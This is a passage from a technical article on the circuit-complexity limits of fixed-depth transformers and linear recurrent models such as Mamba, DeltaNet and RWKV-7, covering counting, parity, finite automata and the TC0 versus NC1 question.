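| Floor counter | TC0 | complete for TC0 |
| Total with a cap that grows with the input | L | at least as hard as a plain count |
| Path through a graph | L | complete for L |

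Counting the 1s in a bit string is in TC0 because threshold circuits can add *n* numbers in constant depth. It is complete for TC0 because the count determines whether at least half of the bits are 1.

A threshold circuit can compute a floor counter that starts from zero in constant depth, even though each update depends on the counter's current value. The counter's value is always the plain running total minus the lowest running total so far, counting the initial 0. On the earlier inputs +2, −3, +1, −1, −2, +3, the plain total ends at 0 and its lowest point is −3, so the counter ends at 3. The circuit can compute all the running totals at once and then compare every pair to find the lowest. The floor counter is just as hard as plain counting, because it is a plain count when no input is negative.

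The reset counter is in TC0 even when some letters add 2 and the remainder shortcut fails. Its updates rotate the values or merge neighbouring ones without changing their cyclic order, so Barrington's construction can't be nested in it. Barrington and Denis Thérien proved that constant depth is enough for every finite automaton of this kind. When every step is 1, the counter's value also gives the parity of the number of steps, so AC0 circuits can't compute it.

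The capped total is in L because a program needs to remember only the current total and its place in the input. Being in L doesn't make it as hard as the path problem. Its restart jumps never cross, since a later starting point never restarts earlier, while the proof that the path problem is L-complete uses graphs whose edges cross freely. The path problem is the only task the table lists as both in L and hard for L, which is why Merrill and colleagues chose it to separate linear from nonlinear recurrences.

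### What is proved and what is assumed

Nobody has proved that any two classes in the chain from TC0 to P differ, not even TC0 and P themselves. AC0, which lies below the chain, has been proved to differ from TC0. Limits that depend on a difference between classes in the chain are therefore conditional on that difference.

| Question | Status in early December 2026 | A limit that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
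| Does AC0 differ from TC0? | yes, proved | constant-depth circuits without threshold gates cannot compute parity |
| Does TC0 differ from NC1? | open | log-precision transformers cannot solve the $S_5$ problem |
| Does NC1 differ from L? | open | architectures inside NC1 cannot solve the path problem |
| Do L-complete problems need a depth of log² *n*? | open | some log-precision nonlinear recurrences need that depth |
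| Does NC, the class of problems with depth $\log^k n$ for some fixed *k*, differ from P? | open | some nonlinear recurrences with more precise numbers need more than any such depth |

To show that linear recurrences cannot solve the path problem, Merrill and colleagues assume that L has no circuits of depth $\log n \cdot \log^* n$, an assumption that falls between the third and fourth rows.

Researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 are different classes, but they are far from proving it. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the question was still open in August 2026. For parity, the best lower bound on the number of wires in a threshold circuit of depth *d* is about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$, with *c* about 2.41. At depth 5 and a million inputs, that is 1.2 million wires, or 1.2 per input. Proving the same kind of bound for an NC1-complete problem, with *c* arbitrarily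 close to 1, would separate the two classes.

The usual style of proof seems unable to go much further. It relies on an efficiently testable property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has. Testing for that property would tell random functions from those with small TC0 circuits, but TC0 circuits appear able to compute functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Researchers call this the natural-proofs barrier. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three.

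AI systems have recently solved several famous problems in complexity theory, but none of these questions. The closest result is the November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply. The Boolean counterpart would be a proof that circuits of polynomial size and depth log² *n* cannot count the solutions of hard search problems. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain that the new theorem doesn't imply this counterpart and provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. A proof that P contains problems that circuits of this size and depth cannot solve would be stronger. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, expects that the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier because their final step is a diagonalisation, so the barrier may not hold forever.

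*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) examined another result from that month. That result implies that Boolean circuits that test whether a list contains repeats need slightly more than linear size, by a factor that grows like a small power of log *n*, but it does not bound their depth.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect the limits above, because the hypothesis concerned the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT, while these limits concern the circuit depth needed for problems already solvable in polynomial time. The proof that L = BPL, part of a release of 722 manuscripts that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe in *Open No More*, shows that randomness adds no power to programs with log *n* bits of memory. Its main statement has been machine-checked, according to *What the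 Machine Invented* (2026). The proof does not give shallower circuits for L. Researchers already had circuits of depth about log *n* with unbounded fan-in for BPL, according to *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (2026), and these have depth log² *n* with bounded fan-in.

Theorists had built many hardness theorems on the hypothesis, and its refutation shows what can happen to a conditional result. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, point out that the conclusions may still be true although the assumption is false. But the theorems no longer support them. Similarly, a proof that TC0 equals NC1 would remove the argument that transformers cannot track the order of five objects, and shallow circuits for L would remove the argument against parallelising log-precision nonlinear recurrences. Few theorists expect either, and it is reasonable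 to rely on the conditional limits, but they are less certain than the result on parity and AC0.

### What the theorems mean at real lengths

All of these statements are asymptotic, meaning they describe how depth grows as *n* increases without limit and ignore constant factors. A circuit of depth $30 \log n$ counts as shallower than one of depth $\log^2 n$, but it is deeper for every input shorter than $2^{30}$ bits, about a billion. The comparison of 16 to 20 with 256 to 400 assumes equal constants, and an engineer would have to measure the actual ones.

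In the theorems on transformers, the number of layers also stays constant while the input grows. But a model with 32 layers has more than log *n* layers for any text shorter than four billion tokens, so depth alone does not prevent it from doing one round of jump doubling per layer on real texts. Training may still not find such a method.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, any given log-precision transformer fails on the $S_5$ problem at infinitely many lengths. The theorem gives no estimate of the first such length, which could be 50 or 50 million. It also does not determine how often the model fails, since a single wrong answer at a given length counts as failure at that length. A test at lengths up to 300 can therefore neither confirm nor refute the limit, although it can show where a particular trained model breaks down.

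Theory and practice can differ widely in both directions. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. For a million variables, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so the exponent is barely smaller than *n* even before including the constant hidden by the *O*. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that the algorithm will never beat the solvers engineers use. Conversely, they note in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could differ from NP while neural networks and other solvers work well on the instances people care about. Similarly, even if an architecture provably can't solve the path problem, a model that uses it could still answer correctly on nearly every graph its users give it.

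## What a fixed-depth transformer can count

A transformer can count letters by averaging over the text so far, without carrying a count from one position to the next. If every query vector is zero, all scores are equal, and position *i* gives a weight of 1/*i* to itself and to each earlier position. If the value is 1 for an "a" and 0 for any other letter, the output at position *i* is the fraction of letters so far that are "a". Multiplying this fraction by *i* gives the count. On the string *abaaabaa*, the results match the plain counter at every position.

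| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | a | a | a | b | a | a |
| Fraction of "a"s so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.75 |
| Position × fraction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

One layer produces all eight fractions at once, but the fraction alone doesn't determine the count. Positions 4 and 8 both hold 0.75, but their counts are 3 and 6. To get the count, the small network after the attention layer has to multiply the fraction by the length, which it can take from the position term PE(*i*). A ReLU network of fixed size computes a function with finitely many straight pieces, so it can only approximate the product of two varying numbers. Some questions about counts don't need the product, such as whether at least half of the letters are "a", which is true exactly when the fraction is 0.5 or more.

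After *n* letters, neighbouring counts give fractions that differ by 1/*n*. To recover the count by rounding, the model must hold the fraction with an error below 1/(2*n*), which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, as many as the count itself. With only eight bits after the binary point, 500 out of 1,000 and 501 out of 1,000 become the same number. Counting therefore needs about log precision. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that a transformer with the same precision at every length cannot recognise the strings of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, although a constant-depth threshold circuit can. Real transformers have fixed precision, so theorems that allow log precision assume more than they have on very long inputs.

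### What counting costs in the weights

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) worked out how large the weights must be for one attention layer to count the spaces in a string of up to *L* characters. Their model is simpler than a real layer, with one head, no position terms and no network after the attention. The string contains only spaces and letters and is followed by an end marker. A linear function turns the output at the end marker into a number that should round to the number of spaces.

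The end marker does the job that the length did above. If its attention weight is γ times that of an ordinary character, *n* spaces and *m* letters give the spaces a share of *n*/(*n* + *m* + γ). Multiplying by the constant γ gives

$$\frac{\gamma n}{n + m + \gamma},$$

which is close to *n* if γ is much larger than the text is long. For a text of 100 spaces, γ = 1,000 gives 90.9, which is wrong, and γ = 20,000 gives 99.502, which rounds to the right answer.

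Shaffy and colleagues proved that no finite weights make the result exact before rounding, and that correct rounding requires γ to grow in proportion to *L*². Two weight vectors can share the multiplication by γ, so the size of each must grow in proportion to *L*. Without the softmax, every space adds the same vector to the output, and weights of a fixed size give an exact count at any length.

Nearly all transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the vector to a fixed length. This removes the magnitude that holds the count, but the count survives in the vector's direction, with less distortion than under softmax alone. When the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the end marker, the divisor grows by 10% under softmax alone and by only 0.5% under normalisation. The multiplication the read-out needs falls from *L*² to $L^{3/2}$. The normalisation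 usually has learned scaling factors, which can share this multiplication with the read-out vector.

| Attention layer | Weight size needed to count up to *L* |
|---|---|
| No softmax, no normalisation | constant |
| Softmax, then normalisation with learned scaling | $L^{3/4}$ |
| Softmax, no normalisation | $L$ |
| Softmax, then normalisation without learned scaling | $L^{3/2}$ |
| Normalisation without learned scaling, then softmax | no size suffices beyond some length |

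The limit in the last row disappears if the model can also learn its query and key matrices. A classifier that picks one of *L* + 1 answers, as a language model picks a token, can work with weights of bounded size because it only has to keep the counts in order. However, it must store a separate vector for each count, and its winning margin shrinks as *L* grows.

These theorems concern what the layer can express. To see what it learns, Shaffy and colleagues trained the version with softmax and no normalisation on four fifths of all possible inputs. There are 31,626 possible combinations of spaces and letters for *L* = 250 and 125,751 for *L* = 500. The *L* = 250 models counted about 99% of the held-out inputs correctly after 20 million training steps, and the *L* = 500 models reached 97 to 98% after 100 million. Only one of the six *L* = 250 runs, and none at *L* = 500, kept the error below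 one half on every input. The weight vectors reached the necessary size early in training, but γ grew far more slowly. With normalisation after the attention and a different optimiser, a model trained for *L* = 1,000 gave the correct count on every input after rounding, so training seems to have been the main obstacle.

The growth in weight size might also explain why some models fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Training on inputs up to length *L* may stop once the weights are large enough for *L*, but weights of that size cannot count correctly at sufficiently larger lengths. Shaffy and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they analysed only a single layer. They also examined Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model. In its last layer, the internal vectors for the counts 91 to 100 were less than half as far apart as those for 1 to 10, although other mechanisms could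 cause this.

### Recounting at every position

None of these layers stores a running count. A transformer layer computes every position from the layer below, so position 6 cannot use a value that position 5 is computing in the same layer. A transformer that passed a counter from token to token, as a recurrent network does, would need *L* − 1 layers for *L* tokens. Shaffy and colleagues note that this limit applies only to that implementation, since a layer can instead sum over all positions.

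Small trained transformers do seem to sum. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) studied two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on a matching task. The model reads 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then must write the same number of response tokens and stop. The transformers solved the task with over 99% accuracy.

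The researchers then stopped a model partway through a sequence, replaced the first layer's output at the latest position with the corresponding vector from another sequence, and let the model continue. If that vector held the count, the model should have continued as in the other sequence. In 96.4% of the tests, it continued as if nothing had changed. The figure was 94.9% for models whose training data contained blank tokens, which prevent a model from inferring the count from the position. In recurrent networks trained on the same task, swapping the part of the state that held the count changed the later output.

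A one-layer version of the model recounts by adding to a sum for each demonstration token and subtracting for each response token, and it stops when the sum reaches zero. Grant and colleagues could move the stopping point with 100% accuracy by manually adding the contribution of an extra token.

They also proved that a transformer needs one attention layer per step to store a running state, so their two-layer models could not have kept one over 20 tokens. The experiment shows what these models do instead, but a model with dozens of layers could use other methods. Shaffy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hosein Hasani and colleagues that found that language models accumulate counts across layers and lose precision on large counts.

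### Each layer as a shallow circuit

Attention combines positions only by summing over them. Merrill and Sabharwal used this to prove that log-precision transformers lie in TC0.

The first tool is a lookup table. Under log precision, a number inside the model has $c \log n$ bits for some constant *c*, so it can take at most $n^c$ values. A circuit can compute any function of it with NOT gates on the input bits, an AND gate for each possible value, and an OR gate for each output bit. This circuit has depth 3 and a polynomial number of gates. The second tool is a threshold circuit of some constant depth *D* that adds *n* such numbers, dropping the lowest digits as a computer does.

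| Step in one attention layer | Tool | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the score of every pair of positions | lookup | 3 |
| Add up the scores at each position | threshold addition | *D* |
| Multiply each value by its share of that total | lookup | 3 |
| Add up the weighted values | threshold addition | *D* |
| Apply the small network | lookup | 3 |

A layer therefore has a depth of 9 + 2*D*. Another lookup of depth 3 turns each token and its position into the first vector, so a model with *d* layers has a depth of

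$$3 + (9 + 2D)\,d.$$

For 32 layers, the circuit's depth is 291 + 64*D*, whatever the length of the text. The circuit would be impractically large. For a million tokens and 20-bit numbers, the table for a single score has 2⁴⁰ AND gates, about a trillion, and there are about a trillion pairs of positions. But TC0 only requires the circuit's size to be polynomial in the length of the text.

The proof works for any scoring function and any network after the attention, as long as they compute with log precision, so the bound holds regardless of training or the choice of activation function. The circuits are also uniform, meaning that a program can write them out while storing only a few counters, such as the current layer, the current position and the table entry it has reached. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes a later version by the same two researchers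 with a stricter form of uniformity, in which a program can answer any question about the circuit's gates and wires in about log *n* steps.

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) considers formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is complete for NC1, so no log-precision transformer can do it for formulas of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

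Without padding, transformers may not be able to solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal showed only that a transformer can evaluate any TC0 circuit written out in its input. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), constant-depth transformers can simulate any uniform family of TC0 circuits if blank tokens are added to the input. Each added position represents a gate or one of a gate's inputs, and the position terms specify how they connect.

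### Numbers with far more bits

Chiang showed that the bound holds even if the number of bits in each number grows like any polynomial in *n*. This addresses the concern that the limit might come from rounding, since researchers define transformers on paper with real numbers. With *n*² bits, a model reading a thousand tokens could use a million bits for every number. Lookup tables no longer work, because a table for *n*²-bit numbers would need more than a polynomial number of gates. The proof instead uses constant-depth threshold circuits, which can add, multiply and divide numbers of this size and can multiply *n* of them together. The circuit replaces the exponential in the softmax with a sum of polynomially many terms, which it computes in parallel.

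To add *n* numbers of very different magnitudes, the circuit sorts them into blocks of similar magnitude, with wide gaps between the blocks, and adds each block exactly. The block with the largest total almost determines the result, and the next largest matters only when the result lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers.

Chiang also avoided rounding altogether for a simplified form of attention, in which each position divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score. If the weights are fractions and the model has no layer normalisation, every number it computes is also a fraction, and the number of bits grows by at most a factor of about *n* per layer.

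A third theorem makes an assumption about the final answer instead of about bits. Suppose a positive output means yes and a negative one means no. If the output is always at least $2^{-p(n)}$ away from zero, for some polynomial *p*, the task is in TC0. A transformer could therefore solve a task outside TC0 only by relying on differences smaller than that, which no computer could measure in practice. Early proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision.

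### Parity and the shrinking effect of one token

Parity seems to contradict this. It is in TC0, but Hahn (2019) argued in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers cannot model it unless they grow with the input.

Hahn's argument relies on averaging. Flipping one bit among 1,000 changes the fraction of 1s by 0.001, and flipping one among a million changes it by 0.000001. In a softmax layer with fixed weights, the scores stay within a fixed range, so in an input of *n* tokens, one position can receive at most a constant times 1/*n* of the attention. Later layers can enlarge the resulting difference only by a constant factor. Hahn concluded that changing one token, other than the last, moves the final output by at most a constant times 1/*n*, as long as the numbers of layers and heads don't depend on *n*.

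Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so two strings with opposite parities can produce almost the same output. Hahn considered a model that predicts the next symbol in strings that may end only after an even number of 1s. As the strings get longer, its predictions become no better than predictions made without knowing the parity.

This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy. An output of +1/*n* for odd strings and −1/*n* for even ones satisfies Hahn's lemma and always has the correct sign. Its size is also far above the margin in the third theorem, so it fits within TC0. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that decides parity without error at every length. However, its cross-entropy, the usual training loss, approaches one bit per string as strings get longer, the same as a coin toss. They added layer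 normalisation, which rescales even a tiny difference to a fixed size, and brought the loss as close to zero as they wanted.

The lemma probably matters more for learning. If a correct solution without normalisation has almost the same loss as guessing, the loss does little to push training towards it.

Hahn proved a stronger limit for hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can make every head in the first layer read only those bits or a few others. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on a bounded number of bits, so flipping one of the others changes the parity but not the output. Softmax attention counts by averaging over the text, which hard attention cannot do. Hahn noted that proving a comparable limit on softmax attention's accuracy in evaluating logical formulas would settle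 a major open problem in complexity theory.

### Shortcuts to automata

Parity is one of many finite automata. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) investigated which automata a transformer can run in far fewer layers than the *T* symbols it reads. They call such a solution a shortcut. A shortcut with about log *T* layers always exists, because attention can combine the transition tables of neighbouring runs of symbols in pairs, as a scan does.

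For some automata, the number of layers doesn't grow with *T*. The construction uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which shows that an automaton can be broken into a chain of simpler ones, somewhat as a whole number can be broken into primes. These automata need only two kinds of part. One is a counter modulo some number, which uniform attention followed by a remainder can compute. The other is a memory cell that keeps the last value written to it, and one head can find that value by attending to the most recent write. Each part takes one layer, and later parts read the results of earlier ones.

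The method fails if the automaton's updates can produce all rearrangements of five objects, or a similarly complex group of rearrangements. Liu and colleagues proved that the conditional limit on the $S_5$ problem applies to all such automata, assuming log precision and polynomial width. Chiang combined these facts into a nearly complete answer for transformers whose attention is split equally among the top-scoring positions. With suitable position terms, these transformers recognise every finite-automaton language that is not NC1-complete, and none of the others unless TC0 equals NC1.

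A constant number of layers can still be large. The general bound on depth for an automaton with *s* states grows like $s^2 \log s$. Before a constant factor, that is 32 for a reset counter with limit 4 and about 330 for one with limit 10. The bound on width grows roughly like the number of possible tables, $s^s$, which is 256 and ten billion for the same two counters.

Liu and colleagues showed that only two layers are enough for a counter that moves up or down by 1 between a floor and a ceiling, whatever the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 3, the counter starts at 0, and the moves are +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1. The counter goes through 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2. Its last contact with either end comes at the fifth move, where it is at 0, and the two moves after that add 2. The model only has to find the last contact and add up the later moves, because neither end has blocked the counter since.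 In a trained model, the researchers found a first-layer head that averaged over all positions, and fourth-layer heads that located the most recent contact with each end.

They also constructed a one-layer solution for parity, in which attention counts the 1s and the network after it takes the remainder modulo 2. The remainder switches between 0 and 1 with every increase in the count, so the network needs more units as the sequence length *T* grows. The construction therefore gives a different network for each length, which is consistent with the proof by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that no single one-layer transformer computes parity for all lengths.

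To test whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The five-object result is compatible with the theorem because log₂ 100 is less than 7, so 16 layers leave room for a shortcut of logarithmic depth. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

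The parity models failed on strings with an unusual share of 1s. A string of 100 random bits has more than 70 1s only about once in 62,000 cases, so the network has little chance to learn in training whether such counts are odd or even. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and the errors depended on the number of 1s, as one would expect if the model counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is odd or even. An LSTM made no errors in the same tests.

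Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position terms during training exposed the model to every position in the longer tests. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause.

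## Linear recurrences: Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7

An LSTM carries a state from one symbol to the next, so it does not have to count over the text again at every position, as a transformer does. A linear recurrence also carries a state, but unlike an LSTM it can be trained with a parallel scan, because the matrix that multiplies the state depends only on the input. Its expressive power depends on which matrices are available.

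If the state starts at zero, and $A_j$ and $b_j$ stand for the matrix and the added term at position $j$, the update $S_t = A(x_t)\,S_{t-1} + b(x_t)$ unrolls to

$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, b_j.$$

Each input contributes a term $b_j$, and every later matrix transforms it.

A layer that can use any matrix is powerful. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) built one and showed that a single layer can track the order of five objects. But a full $d \times d$ matrix requires $d^2$ new numbers for every token, and Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) warn in *Streaming Recurrent Memory* that long products of unrestricted matrices can vanish or explode. Designers therefore restrict the matrix to a family that needs less computation and keeps these products stable.

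### Diagonal matrices and parity

A diagonal matrix multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor and never mixes entries. S4, an early linear recurrence, uses the same matrix at every position, so the influence of an earlier input depends only on how long ago it came. In Mamba, the factors depend on the input. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) write each factor as $\exp(\Delta(x)\lambda)$, where the input determines $\Delta(x) \ge 0$ and $\lambda \le 0$ is a learned constant. With $\lambda = -1$, a $\Delta$ of 0 keeps the entry, 0.7 roughly halves it, and 20 leaves about two billionths of it. A Mamba layer can therefore erase an entry and write a new value, so it can store the last value written.

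Every factor in Mamba lies between 0 and 1, which is a problem for parity because multiplying by these factors can't flip the state's sign. A diagonal layer with negative factors solves parity with a single number as its state. The state starts at 1, and the layer multiplies it by −1 for every 1 in the string and by +1 for every 0. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state goes through −1, −1, 1, −1, ending negative because the number of 1s is odd. The state takes only two values, so one bit is enough to store it for a string of any length.

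Multiplying by positive factors never flips a sign. A layer that only adds could count the 1s, but the count outgrows any fixed number of bits. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Yash Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that Mamba cannot compute parity at every length if its numbers have a fixed number of bits. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended this in 2025 to linear recurrences with non-diagonal matrices. To compute parity, at least one layer needs a negative eigenvalue, which means that its matrix reverses some direction of the state. Grazzi and colleagues modify Mamba to allow negative factors by replacing each factor $a$ with $2a - 1$, which moves the range from (0, 1] to (−1, 1].

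A negative factor helps only if the input determines when it applies. A fixed factor of −1, as in a version of S4, flips the sign of the state at every position, whatever the symbol is.

Counting modulo a larger number needs complex factors. For the reset counter with limit 4, the layer can multiply the state by $i$, a quarter turn in the complex plane, at every "a". On *abaaabaa* the state is then $i, i, -1, -i, 1, 1, i, -1$, which represents the counts 1, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2. One layer cannot do this with negative factors alone.

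### The order of swaps

Diagonal matrices commute, so multiplying the two entries of the state by 2 and 3 and then by 5 and 7 gives the same result in either order. The added term $b$ makes the state depend on order in some cases. For example, "erase and write 5" followed by "erase and write 7" leaves 7. A clever choice of added terms might also record the order of swaps, which erase nothing.

Shakerinava and colleagues proved that one diagonal layer with a fixed number of bits cannot track objects through swaps, whatever function reads out its state. Suppose some swap multiplies an entry of the state by 0.9. Repeating the swap 200 times returns the objects to where they were, but shrinks the entry's distance from its resting value to less than a billionth of what it was, so after rounding the entry is the same wherever it started. Inserting those 200 swaps between any two inputs therefore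 erases the entry's information without changing the correct answer, so a layer that always answers correctly must be able to do so without that entry. Entries that grow, or that drift by a fixed amount per step, are equally useless.

The remaining entries can only rotate around a centre. Changing $h$ to $-h$ is a half turn around 0, and changing $h$ to $2 - h$ is a half turn around 1. Applying the first and then the second changes $h$ to $h + 2$. An input that repeats this pair a thousand times moves the state by 2,000, and with enough repeats the state no longer fits in any fixed number of bits. All rotations of an entry must therefore share a centre, which means they commute. One diagonal layer can therefore track a set of reversible changes only if their order never matters.

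Two diagonal layers can track three objects. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2. Each possible swap sends position $p$ to $m - p$ modulo 3, where $m$ is 1 for swapping 0 and 1, 0 for swapping 1 and 2, and 2 for swapping 0 and 2. The lower layer multiplies its state by −1 at every swap. The upper layer adds $m$ when that sign is positive and subtracts it when the sign is negative, counting modulo 3 by turning a complex number through thirds of a circle. The object's position is then the sign times the sum of its starting position and the upper layer's count. Here is an object that starts at position 0:

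| Swap | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower layer: sign | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Upper layer: count modulo 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign × (start + count), modulo 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The lower layer flips a sign and the upper layer adds, and the order of operations doesn't matter within either layer. Order matters across the two layers because the lower layer's sign determines what the upper layer adds. Shakerinava and colleagues give a similar construction for all six rearrangements of three objects. Training from ordinary starting weights did not produce this construction, but a model that started close enough to it did learn the task.

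In general, $k$ diagonal layers can track exactly those groups of changes that break down into a chain of $k$ commutative parts. Tracking rearrangements of four objects takes three layers. The rearrangements of five objects have no such chain, so no number of diagonal layers is enough. The result does not depend on any conjecture, but it assumes a fixed number of bits.

The 2024 result by Merrill and colleagues covers models with log precision, and its limit on tracking five objects assumes that TC0 differs from NC1. The proof starts from the sum above. For diagonal matrices, each product $A_t \cdots A_{j+1}$ is a separate product of ordinary numbers for every entry of the state. TC0 circuits can multiply $n$ such numbers and add the $n$ results. In S4 the product is a power of one fixed matrix, which TC0 circuits can also compute. A model with a fixed number of layers therefore stays in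 TC0, the same bound that holds for transformers. Albert Gu and colleagues' 2021 argument that models like S4 can simulate any recurrent network relied on an unlimited number of layers.

### A reflection that swaps two entries

DeltaNet has a matrix that is not diagonal, and the formula comes from its use of the state as a memory. The state $S$ stores values under keys, and multiplying $S$ by a key $k$ returns the value stored there. To store a new value $v$, DeltaNet computes the difference between $v$ and what the memory currently returns, and adds a fraction of that difference:

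$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta\,(v - S_{t-1}k)\,k^\top = S_{t-1}(I - \beta k k^\top) + \beta v k^\top.$$

This is a linear recurrence written with the matrix on the right. The input chooses $k$, $v$ and $\beta$.

The matrix $I - \beta kk^\top$ leaves every direction perpendicular to $k$ unchanged and multiplies the direction of $k$ by $1 - \beta|k|^2$. When $\beta|k|^2 = 1$, that factor is 0 and the old value under $k$ disappears. When $\beta|k|^2 = 2$, the factor is −1 and the matrix is a reflection. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt 2$ and $\beta = 2$, the correction $\beta kk^\top$ has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. Subtracting it from the identity leaves a matrix with 0s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, which swaps the two entries of the state. In a longer state, a vector $k$ with $1/\sqrt2$ in one place, $-1/\sqrt2$ in another and zeros elsewhere swaps those two entries and leaves the rest alone.

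Such swaps build a shuffle of three objects. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a short program in which three variables start as *x*, *y*, *z* = 0, 1, 2 and exchange values. If the state holds the three values, one reflection carries out each exchange:

| Exchange | State after it |
|---|---|
| start | (0, 1, 2) |
| *x* and *y* | (1, 0, 2) |
| *y* and *z* | (1, 2, 0) |
| *x* and *y* | (2, 1, 0) |

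If the program swapped *y* and *z* first and then *x* and *y*, the state after two steps would be (2, 0, 1) instead of (1, 2, 0), so one layer's state reflects the order of the swaps. The same method works for five objects, so a single DeltaNet layer with reflections can solve an NC1-complete problem. No log-precision transformer can do this if TC0 differs from NC1.

The original DeltaNet kept $\beta|k|^2$ between 0 and 1, so it could only shrink the state along $k$. Grazzi and colleagues raised the upper limit to 2. This small change to the formula lets the model compute parity and perform swaps.

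### Several reflections, overwrites and tables

DeltaNet applies one reflection per token. DeltaProduct, which Julien Siems and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies a product of several, and the designer chooses how many. Two reflections make a rotation. For example, swapping the entries of $(x, y)$ gives $(y, x)$, and then flipping the sign of the first entry gives $(-y, x)$, a quarter turn. Repeated quarter turns take (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), so a DeltaProduct layer with two reflections per token can run the reset counter using only real numbers. More reflections per token require more computation, because the matrices are no longer diagonal.

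RWKV-7 uses the matrix

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(w) - \lambda\,\kappa\,(a \odot \kappa)^\top,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the input determines $w$, $a$, $\kappa$ and $\lambda$. Like DeltaNet's matrix, it is diagonal apart from a correction built from two vectors, and theorists call both designs diagonal-plus-low-rank. DeltaNet's matrix is always symmetric, but RWKV-7's need not be, and this makes some operations much easier. With the right choice of the four quantities, one step of RWKV-7 replaces a single entry of the state by any weighted sum of the other entries, for example $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ by $(x_1, x_2, 2x_1 + 5x_2)$.

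DeltaNet needs three steps even to add one entry to another. Merrill and colleagues use, in order, $\beta = 2$, $k = (1, 1)$; $\beta = \tfrac12$, $k = (1, 0)$; and $\beta = \tfrac13$, $k = (1, 2)$. These steps take (3, 4) to (−11, −10), then to (−5.5, −10), and finally to (3, 7).

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić et al., 2025) introduced permutation-diagonal models, which use a different family of matrices, $A = PD$, where $D$ is diagonal and $P$ has a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere. Such a $P$ is a table in matrix form, with each column giving the next value for one current value. For the reset counter in which some letters add 2, the table for adding 2 is (2, 3, 0, 0). If the state (0, 0, 0, 1) marks the value 3, multiplying it by this table's $P$ gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which marks 0. One layer can run any finite automaton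 in this way, with one entry of the state for each value.

An unrestricted matrix can do this too, but it scales poorly with the size of the state. The product of two permutation-diagonal matrices is also permutation-diagonal and takes only one multiplication per column to compute. The scan therefore never has to handle a full matrix, unlike the scans for DeltaNet and RWKV-7.

### The PNC1 bound

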